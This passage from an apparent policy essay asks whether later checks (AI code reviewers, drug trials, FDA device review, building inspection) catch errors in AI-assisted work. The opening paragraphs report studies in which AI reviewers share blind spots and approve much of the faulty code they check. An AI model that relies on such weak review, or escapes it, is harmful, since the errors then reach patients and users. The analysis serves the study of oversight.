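Most of this research is about answering questions. Checking finished work is a different task, and may well be easier. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of code that the same models had written, each with a mathematically proven security flaw. When asked to look for flaws, the models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, so even a model that checks its own work can catch many of its errors. But all the code was flawed, so a model that flagged everything would have got a perfect score.

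Adding a second model as a reviewer may catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-generated code and text. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. The second model may just have been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model alone. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

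Reviewers also struggle to catch errors that an earlier check missed. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three recent Claude models review 55 faulty pieces of AI-written code that had passed a standard set of tests and failed only a stricter set. Even at the highest effort setting tested, each model approved between 45% and 51% of the faulty code. This probably overstates the problem, because in 32 of the 55 cases the stricter tests may have checked for things the original task didn't require. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that makes a code-review tool. Still, a check that catches about half of the remaining errors falls far short of the 95% in the invented example.

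*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a clear case of a shared blind spot. Medical coding rules forbid using a code for the cause of an injury as the main diagnosis. The researchers planted a violation of this rule in some software and had four AI reviewers examine it five times each. None of them caught it in any run. Two of the four were built on models from the same company, so the reviewers were not fully independent. A fifth reviewer with the same blind spot would not have helped, but a person who knew the rule could have caught the error.

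That suggests adding AI reviewers to human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of scientific papers. When an AI reviewer raised a point that the humans had not, it was correct 81.8% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Adding one AI reviewer to a panel therefore helps a good deal, but adding a second helps less.

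Some checks avoid the problem because they don't rely on anyone's judgment about the design. If engineers load a beam until it bends, the result does not depend on what a model learned in training. A shared blind spot could still affect which loads they choose to test, but not whether the beam holds under those loads.

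## Do drug trials catch the errors of AI-designed medicines?

A clinical trial tests a drug much as loading tests a beam. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment) and compare how the two groups do. Both tests work the same way whether a person or an AI produced the design, so drug approval is a very strong case for leaving AI's errors to a downstream check, at least as long as AI does not also help to run the trial.

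### From a molecule to a medicine

Suppose a model proposes a molecule that should block a protein involved in a disease. Chemists make the molecule and test it on cells, then on animals. They may find that it does not attach to the protein, breaks down too quickly or damages the liver. A supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, notes that the search for a molecule that attaches to its target covers only some of the properties a drug needs.

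If the results are good enough, the company tests the drug in people. The group sizes below are the FDA's, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Errors it can catch | Who suffers from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | No people | A molecule that misses its target or poisons animals | Animals |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people | Common harmful reactions, doses that are too high | The first people ever to take the drug |
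| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | A drug that does nothing for the disease | Patients who spend months on a useless drug |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | A benefit that earlier appeared by luck, less common side effects | A larger group of patients |
| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Rare or slow side effects | The public |

The first people to take a new drug have less protection than later patients. In August 2025 Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs with computer simulation and machine learning, stopped work on an experimental leukaemia drug called SGR-2921 after two deaths that IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, describes as treatment-related. The software was not necessarily at fault, since volunteers have also died in trials of drugs that chemists designed without AI. The trial kept the drug from the public but could not protect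 the two people who died, so trials only partly meet the condition that a check come before serious harm. Researchers reduce the danger by starting with low doses and small groups, and volunteers agree to the risk in advance.

### How often do AI-discovered drugs succeed?

Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count in 2024. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Only 24 had Phase I results and 10 had Phase II results.

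*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives newer figures from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health data company. Over the latest three years, AI-enabled drugs at small, young companies did substantially better in Phase I than other drugs at similar companies, and about equally well in Phase II.

| Phase | All drugs (FDA figures) | AI-discovered drugs (2024 count) | AI-enabled drugs at small companies (2026 report) |
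|---|---|---|---|
| I | About 70% | 88% (21 of 24) | 75% |
| II | About 33% | 40% (4 of 10) | About the same as similar companies' other drugs |
| III | 25% to 30% | None had completed it | Too few to analyse |

The Phase I advantage is uncertain. With only 24 drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, and the bottom of that range matches the FDA's average for all drugs. Other writers use a lower average, which makes AI look better. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, for example, puts the historical rate at 40% to 65%. It also reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI projects work on diseases and types of molecule that scientists already understand well, where safety problems are less likely.

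Companies also use the label "AI-discovered" inconsistently. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, some use it if a model helped to find the starting molecule, while others mean that AI drove the whole process. Much of the data in the 2024 count also came from the companies themselves.

It is not surprising that AI would help more in Phase I than in Phase II, because Phase I mainly tests the molecule, meaning its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase II tests the biological idea that acting on this target will help patients. Models seem to have become good at designing molecules with the properties Phase I tests, but there is little sign that they are better than people at choosing targets. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes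 the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper's judgment that AI's clinical impact has been "disappointingly limited".

Several well-known AI drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that never got beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy. In these cases, trials protected patients in general, because the drugs that did not work never went on sale.

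Companies also abandon drugs for reasons other than errors caught in trials. The developers of DSP-1181, another AI-designed molecule, dropped it after Phase I even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often drop drugs for business reasons or because of competition.

There is also no record yet of how AI-discovered drugs behave after approval. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any, according to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the agency should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

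### How many useless drugs could pass?

A high failure rate shows that trials stop many drugs, but not what share of the bad ones they stop, because a useless drug that passes looks like a success. The statistical threshold for passing gives a better idea. By convention, researchers accept that a drug works if a useless drug would do as well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. If companies put 1,000 useless drugs through one Phase III trial each, about 25 would pass. If regulators required success in two separate trials, on average fewer than one would pass.

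In the formula for escapes, one such trial catches 97.5% of useless drugs. If AI doubles the number of useless drugs that reach Phase III, the number that pass by luck doubles too. The calculation also depends on the trial being honest, well run, and designed to measure something patients care about. A drug might improve a blood test result without helping anyone live longer or feel better.

### The case of rentosertib

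Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and often kills. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico went from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development in about 18 months. A Phase I trial then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers, so it could not show whether blocking TNIK helps damaged lungs.

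The first evidence on that came from a Phase IIa trial in China, which Insilico published in 2025. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how researchers randomly divided 71 patients into four groups, which took 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients stayed on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium, but these were rare.

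The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports an average gain of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day and an average loss of 20.3 mL on placebo. The gap of nearly 120 mL is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and testing three dosing schedules made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. Twelve weeks is also a short time to study a disease that people live with for years.

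Phase III should give a much better answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, and called this the first Phase III trial of a drug created with generative AI. Drug Target Review reports that the company plans to recruit 320 patients across China and treat them for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing who is on the placebo. Even the first patient will not finish until September 2027. If TNIK is the wrong target, the trial has a good chance of showing that without anyone having to examine the model used to choose it.

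### What the FDA asks about AI

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 leaves out drug discovery, so in practice the agency relies on later tests to catch errors by the AI model that designed a new molecule. The exclusion may not rest only on a judgment that trials are good enough, since the law firm Troutman (2025) reads it as consistent with the limits of the FDA's authority.

For AI whose output does serve as evidence about a drug, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends seven steps:

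1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and say what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model can be trusted in this role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the role.

The third step combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, everyone stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. Its prediction alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could leave someone at home during a dangerous reaction, so the risk is high.

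In the agency's other example, a manufacturer uses AI to check from images that each vial contains the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could also have serious consequences. But workers separately measure a sample of vials from every batch, so less depends on the model and the risk is only medium. A later, independent check reduces what the company has to prove about its model.

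The agency says that this risk comes from the decision, not the model itself, but for a high-risk use it may still ask for details of the model's design, its training and the data its developers used. A drug company that built its own model can provide these details, but one that uses another firm's general-purpose model may not know them unless the developer has shared them. Requiring developers to disclose them to drug companies would make the agency's check work better.

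None of this is binding, and the guidance is still a draft. The FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly issued ten principles. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) asks companies to define what each AI system is for, document their data, match their testing to the risk, test how people and AI perform together, and re-evaluate systems over time. The principles cover evidence about drugs, not drug discovery, and McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that they are not formal guidance.

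The EU's AI Act adds little here. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) says the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply to most uses of AI in developing and making medicines.

### When AI helps to run the trial

A trial becomes less independent when a model, and not patients' bodies, supplies part of the result.

Simulated control patients are the clearest example of how a trial can miss a model's errors. Instead of giving some patients a placebo, researchers could use a model to predict how the treated patients would have done without the drug. Suppose untreated patients lose 20 mL of lung capacity in twelve weeks, but the model predicts a loss of 60 mL. A useless drug would then appear to save 40 mL. Recruiting more patients would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. A safer design keeps a real placebo group and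 uses the predictions only to adjust for differences between patients. Because patients still receive either the drug or the placebo at random, bad predictions are unlikely to make a useless drug look effective.

AI can also read the scans or tissue samples that show whether patients have improved. If it makes random mistakes in both groups, the drug's benefit becomes harder to see, and a good drug may fail. A worse error can occur if the drug changes how the tissue looks without treating the disease, because the model might then record a false improvement only in the treated group. Hiding from the model who took the drug would not prevent this. One safeguard is to leave the final reading to a person. IntuitionLabs notes that pathologists remain responsible for the final interpretation when they use AIM-NASH, a tool for assessing liver samples, though they may come to approve whatever it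 suggests.

A model that recommends a dose is less likely to distort the trial's result, because the trial tests the dose that patients take. If the dose is too low, the drug will probably fail the trial. But if it is too high, volunteers may be harmed before anyone notices. A trial of one dose also cannot show that another would have been better.

The FDA and EMA expect AI to reduce animal testing before human trials by better predicting which drugs will be toxic. This could spare many animals and might improve on tests in rats, which often respond differently from people. But if one model designs a molecule, another predicts that it is safe, and both were trained on the same toxicity data, they may miss the same toxic effect, which would then first appear in Phase I volunteers.

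Companies also use AI to write up their trials. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects their claims, including one from Merck that AI cut the time for a reviewed first draft from 180 hours to 80 and halved the errors. It adds that the savings were reported by firms that use or sell these tools and that nobody has independently replicated them. The FDA's draft does not cover the use of AI to write submissions, provided that this use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition matters because a fluent summary that omits a side effect could mislead the person deciding whether to approve the drug.

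### Rare side effects and changing products

Even a trial that uses no AI can miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case, and doctors might blame that case on something else. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure. Smaller trials miss more. Even if all 320 patients in rentosertib's Phase III trial took the drug, a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000 people would have only a 27% chance of appearing.

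Trials can miss a reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000, but this is not a strong argument for regulating the model, because its developer cannot know which molecules will cause such a reaction either. Monitoring after approval is a more promising remedy. However, companies now also use AI to sort reports of side effects, and a model that filters out unusual reports would hide the rare reactions that monitoring is meant to find.

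Trials also catch few manufacturing mistakes, because patients in a trial do not take the vials that leave the factory five years later. Testing samples from each batch helps catch faults that affect many vials, but if only 1 vial in 1,000 is underfilled, measuring 50 of them has about a 5% chance of finding one. An AI system that inspects every vial could do much better, so removing AI from the factory might let more errors through.

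Treatments tailored to one person are even harder to check. Primack and Rychlewski describe a Phase III trial in which Moderna and Merck use an AI model to choose targets in each patient's tumour. Such a trial can show that patients do better on average when the model chooses the targets, but it can't check the model's choices for patients treated after approval. The model is in effect part of the product, so if the companies update it, the trial's evidence may no longer apply.

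### More molecules than trials

Drug approval largely meets the condition that every product go through the check, since a company cannot legally sell a new medicine without it. The exceptions include dietary supplements in the United States and poisons, which nobody would submit for approval. Trial capacity is a bigger worry. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, reports that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, mostly for tasks such as designing molecules. The industry already spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and only around 12% of candidates win approval.

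If AI produces many more drug candidates, they will have to wait for money, volunteers and hospitals. This should cause delays rather than careless approvals, because the law does not let a drug skip its trials when there is a queue. But delays create pressure to relax the trials. In the autumn of 2026, US health officials announced measures to speed up trials. Faster recruitment or paperwork need not weaken the check, but shorter trials with fewer patients would catch fewer errors.

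### Good drugs that nobody tests

Companies can also shorten the queue by having AI decide which drugs to test. Some firms now simulate trials with virtual patients. Beasley reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, predicted that a muscular dystrophy drug from Novartis would bring no significant benefit, two months before the real trial missed its goal. The firm got five of six such predictions right. But by the FDA's figures, 70% to 75% of drugs in Phase III do not move on, so someone who predicted failure every time would have roughly an even chance of doing at least as well on six typical Phase III trials.

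Trials will probably expose a bad drug that a model selects for testing, but they can't catch the model's mistake when it rejects a good one, because that drug is never tested. A model that is too pessimistic would therefore deprive patients of treatments without their knowing. Trials also reject some good drugs. Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% to 90% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for, so 10% to 20% of drugs that work as well as expected will fail by chance.

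The six conditions do not cover the loss of good molecules that models wrongly reject, because they concern bad products that get through. Drug companies have a strong financial reason to avoid this loss, so a legal duty on model developers is less necessary. They could also measure it by running laboratory tests on a random few of the molecules their models reject. Testing a bad molecule at that stage costs little and puts no volunteer at risk.

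## Do medical device rules catch the errors of AI used in care?

Researchers can test a drug in a trial without considering how a model came up with the molecule, but anyone reviewing a medical device that uses AI has to consider the model, because doctors and patients act on its output. Yet the FDA lets most AI devices go on sale without first being tested on patients, even though it requires trials for new drugs.

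### Clearance by resemblance

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). The company picks a similar device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that its own has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. Of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list up to August 2024, 877 took this route, 22 took a stricter route for new kinds of device, and two went through full approval, the most demanding route (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

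Suppose a company has a program that marks possible lung tumours on chest scans. It might run the program on several hundred stored scans that radiologists have labelled, and show that it finds about as many tumours as an earlier program. This is a reasonable test of whether the program can detect tumours, but it does not show whether patients live longer or have more needless biopsies when their radiologists use it.

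Small losses can also add up, because each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. Reviewers might accept a program that finds 1 percentage point fewer tumours than its predicate, because so small a difference could be due to chance. After five such clearances, the newest program could find 5 points fewer than the original. Windecker and colleagues add that a company may even use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

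Public records often don't show whether a company tested its device clinically. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices, said they had done none for 218, and did not say either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used past data, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomly assigning them, and 12 were randomised. The records don't describe the design of the other 259.

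In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials mainly measured an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life, and most measured accuracy. The count is probably too low, because the researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed many that companies began after clearance. Even so, a doctor choosing between two of these devices will rarely find out which one helps patients more.

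### What recalls reveal

AI devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, as would be expected if the lack of testing lets faulty devices through. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

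They also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This could mean that better testing before sale would have caught the faults. But many AI devices were new when the study ended, so only early recalls had had time to happen. (The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.)

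The link between testing and recalls looks weaker in a newer study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had counted. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the devices also differed in other ways, and manufacturers recalled 12.1% of those that included hardware and 2.1% of those that were purely software. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. Both estimates are so uncertain that there may be no difference.

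Recalls also undercount the faults that the rules miss, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company can recall the device. If a program misses a small tumour, the patient may not find out for two years and may never suspect the software. The recall rate of about 5% or 6% is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of devices with a fault serious enough to warrant a recall.

### The sepsis tool that skipped the gate

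Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, shows how much a company's own tests can leave out. Researchers usually summarise such a tool's accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect tool scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, covering more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results also varied greatly from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so the tool did slightly worse than chance in at least one setting.

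Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of US hospitals used the tool and that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. If 7 of every 100 patients had sepsis, only two or three of the 18 flagged would have it, and the tool would miss the other four or five cases. Staff who follow up about 15 false alarms for every two or three real cases will probably begin to ignore the alerts.

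The tool appears to have spread through hospitals without FDA clearance. The FDA's current guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a medical device, but that doesn't protect patients if the developer never submits the software for review. Even a 510(k) review might not have caught the problem. If Epic had submitted results from its own three sites, the tool might well have looked good enough for clearance.

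Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but most alerts were still false and performance still varied between institutions.

### When the doctor is the check

Some medical software legally needs no clearance. Congress decided in 2016 that software is not a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

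1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports the decisions of a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not primarily rely on the software.

The FDA used to treat software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It relaxed this position in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, but it has not defined "clinically appropriate". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*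 (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made the change without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a revision of this size.

For example, a program can now recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays without counting as a medical device. It still counts as one if it also analyses laboratory signals to identify the infection. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can also be exempt from review, but not if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The hospital assistant that recommends drug doses to a pharmacist might be exempt too, if the pharmacist has the time and information to check each dose.

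The new exemption is somewhat circular, because a doctor may consult the software to find out whether there is only one good option. In practice, the maker first decides whether its product is exempt, and if the maker is mistaken, the FDA may not find out until something goes wrong.

The fourth condition in effect relies on the doctor to catch errors. This can work well, because a doctor who knows the patient may spot a mistake that no general test would reveal. But a doctor who reads the recommendation before forming an opinion does not judge it very independently. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and says it gets worse when there is little time. That is one reason urgent alerts still count as devices. A doctor with 30 patients to see before the evening may rush routine decisions too.

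The FDA also recommends that makers of exempt software tell doctors how they developed it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. Like a drug company, a firm that built its tool on another company's general-purpose model can pass on this information only if that company shares it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to go further and make technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

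### Chatbots that give medical advice

Software that gives recommendations to patients cannot use this exemption, but a chatbot that answers medical questions may still avoid FDA review. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, and the company largely controls how it describes that use. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, for example, draws on a user's medical records to give more relevant answers, but the company describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", Futurism reports.

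In a survey cited in Rock Health's *Doctor Who?*, 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information, twice as many as a year earlier. The same newsletter describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who says ChatGPT told him to "wait it out" when he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. If his account is accurate, no one was in a position to stop the mistake before it reached him.

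Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argues that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device, because people will obviously use it to diagnose their symptoms and the product does little to prevent this. But in January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that products "simply providing information" need no FDA regulation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*. It is hard to tell where providing information ends in a conversation, because a patient who asks what causes chest pain may then describe his own pain and ask whether he should go to hospital.

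The present rule may discourage companies from improving their chatbots. Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, an advocacy piece, argues that a company takes on legal risk if it tries to make its chatbot better at diagnosis, since that would show an intention to diagnose. The piece favors less regulation, but its argument also supports a rule based on how people actually use a product.

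A company can get FDA clearance for a medical chatbot if it restricts the chatbot enough. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc. According to McGuireWoods, the company calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients interact with a large language model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm works out the dose. Steptoe adds that the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, although more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Far more people rely on chatbots that the FDA has never reviewed than on UpDoc's tightly limited product.

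For these chatbots, it matters less whether regulation applies to the model or the product, because the company that trains the model often sells the product too. A duty to test the chatbot's medical advice would then fall on the same company either way.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring more evidence would also keep good tools from patients for longer, and some now look very good. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both had to ask questions and order tests before diagnosing the patient. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

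Differences this large make it hard to argue that keeping such a system out of hospitals is the cautious choice, but they do not show how well it would perform there. The study used simulated patients, who do not forget to mention a medicine or leave before test results arrive, and very hard cases, which normally go to specialists. It also measured diagnoses, not whether patients recovered.

Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors misdiagnose 10% of a million patients a year, and that a new tool would reduce this to 8%. Delaying its release for a year-long trial would lead to 20,000 avoidable misdiagnoses. But if the tool would raise the rate to 12%, releasing it untested would cause 20,000 extra misdiagnoses every year until somebody noticed. If both outcomes are equally likely, the trial makes no difference on average in the first year and prevents misdiagnoses after that. If the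 tool has a 90% chance of being good, the delay adds 16,000 misdiagnoses on average, and the trial makes up for them only if a bad tool would otherwise have gone unnoticed for another eight years.

The best policy depends on how often AI tools used in care fail and how quickly anyone finds out. Neither is well known, partly because so few companies have run trials. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) welcomes lighter rules and cites an estimate that widespread use of AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year. But that estimate covers the use of AI in general, so it doesn't show how much lighter rules would save.

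Hospitals can also test a tool without keeping it from everyone. They could introduce it at different times, in a random order, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Or a hospital could run the tool for a few months without showing doctors its advice, then compare that advice with the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

### Is the product tested the product in use?

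An AI device may work differently from one hospital to another, because hospitals use different scanners, keep their records differently and treat different patients. Staff may also use a device for something its maker never tested. Ren and colleagues looked at reports of problems with AI devices and found that the most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, which affected 12 of them. Even the most careful review before sale is unlikely to catch this.

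The software also changes, and a company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeated reviews, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what new risks the changes might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

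For the lung tumour program, a plan might let the company retrain the software for a new brand of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of 1,000 scans. This is a sensible way to keep checking a product as it changes. But if the company tests many versions on the same scans, it may end up with software that does better on those scans than on others. A plan also covers only changes the company can foresee, which is a problem if its product relies on a general-purpose model that another firm updates.

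In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, summarises the main ideas. The FDA would test the finished device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". It would ask for more evidence for devices that act with little supervision or whose wrong answers could do serious harm. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a chatbot's answer would not make the answer count as less directive.

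No test can cover every conversation a patient might have, so the FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. A device would first take standard tests of skills such as knowing medicine, recognising emergencies, and answering consistently when a question is reworded. The company might then try it on past cases, with actors playing patients, or in a study with real patients. Experts independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer would judge the answers. The FDA would accept another language model as a judge if it were equally independent, but coming from a different company would not be enough, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

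The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, because a study before sale tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice, and that it may need new legal powers for the monitoring.

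Monitoring suits a changing product better than a single approval does, but it lets faults harm some patients before anyone fixes them. It also depends on the company finding out when its product was wrong. A hospital can compare the tumour program's reading of a scan with a later biopsy, but a company that sells a chatbot will seldom learn whether a user's chest pain turned out to be a heart attack.

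## Do building codes catch errors in AI-assisted design?

Building codes set the loads a beam must carry, how much spare strength it needs and how well it must resist fire, but they have few rules about how to design it. An engineer who takes the beam's size from an AI model has to meet the same limits as one who works it out by hand. A concrete beam also changes little once it is built, while a company can update a chatbot every week.

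Officials approve buildings mostly on the basis of drawings and calculations, which people can get wrong or skip. Drug trials look similar because they also work without any knowledge of the AI model, but they test the product itself. Researchers give a drug to people and measure what happens, while no one tests a finished hotel by loading it until it breaks.

### From drawing to building site

Suppose an engineer asks an AI model to widen a concrete slab on an existing drawing from 325 to 350 cm. The wider slab needs more steel bars inside it, but the model changes only the width. Several people then have a chance to notice the missing bars.

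| Step | What people examine | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's calculations | Whether each part can carry its load | The loads and dimensions that go into the calculation |
| Engineer's seal, a stamp accepting legal responsibility | Whatever the engineer chooses to recheck | Work by colleagues and software |
| Plan review, before the city grants a permit | Whether the drawings follow the code | Many of the engineer's calculations |
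| Review of shop drawings, from which a factory makes the parts | Whether the parts match the design | The design itself |
| Site inspection | Whether the builders follow the approved drawings | The design, and anything already covered up |

If the engineer redoes the calculation, they will notice the missing bars. If they don't, a plan reviewer with hundreds of other details to check may not count the bars. The site inspector probably will count them, but will find as many as the drawing shows and approve the work. Inspection is good at catching builders who depart from a drawing, but it often misses mistakes in the drawing itself.

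Most new buildings need a permit, and officials review the plans before anyone moves in, so these checks are widespread and happen early enough to protect the occupants. It is less certain that they can detect design errors, are independent of the designer, or cover the building as built. They failed badly in two disasters that predate the current wave of AI.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways, one directly below the other, fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, both hung from long steel rods that ran up to the roof. The company making the steelwork had trouble with this arrangement and proposed two sets of shorter rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. The connections between the upper walkway and its rods then had to carry both walkways, about twice the original load.

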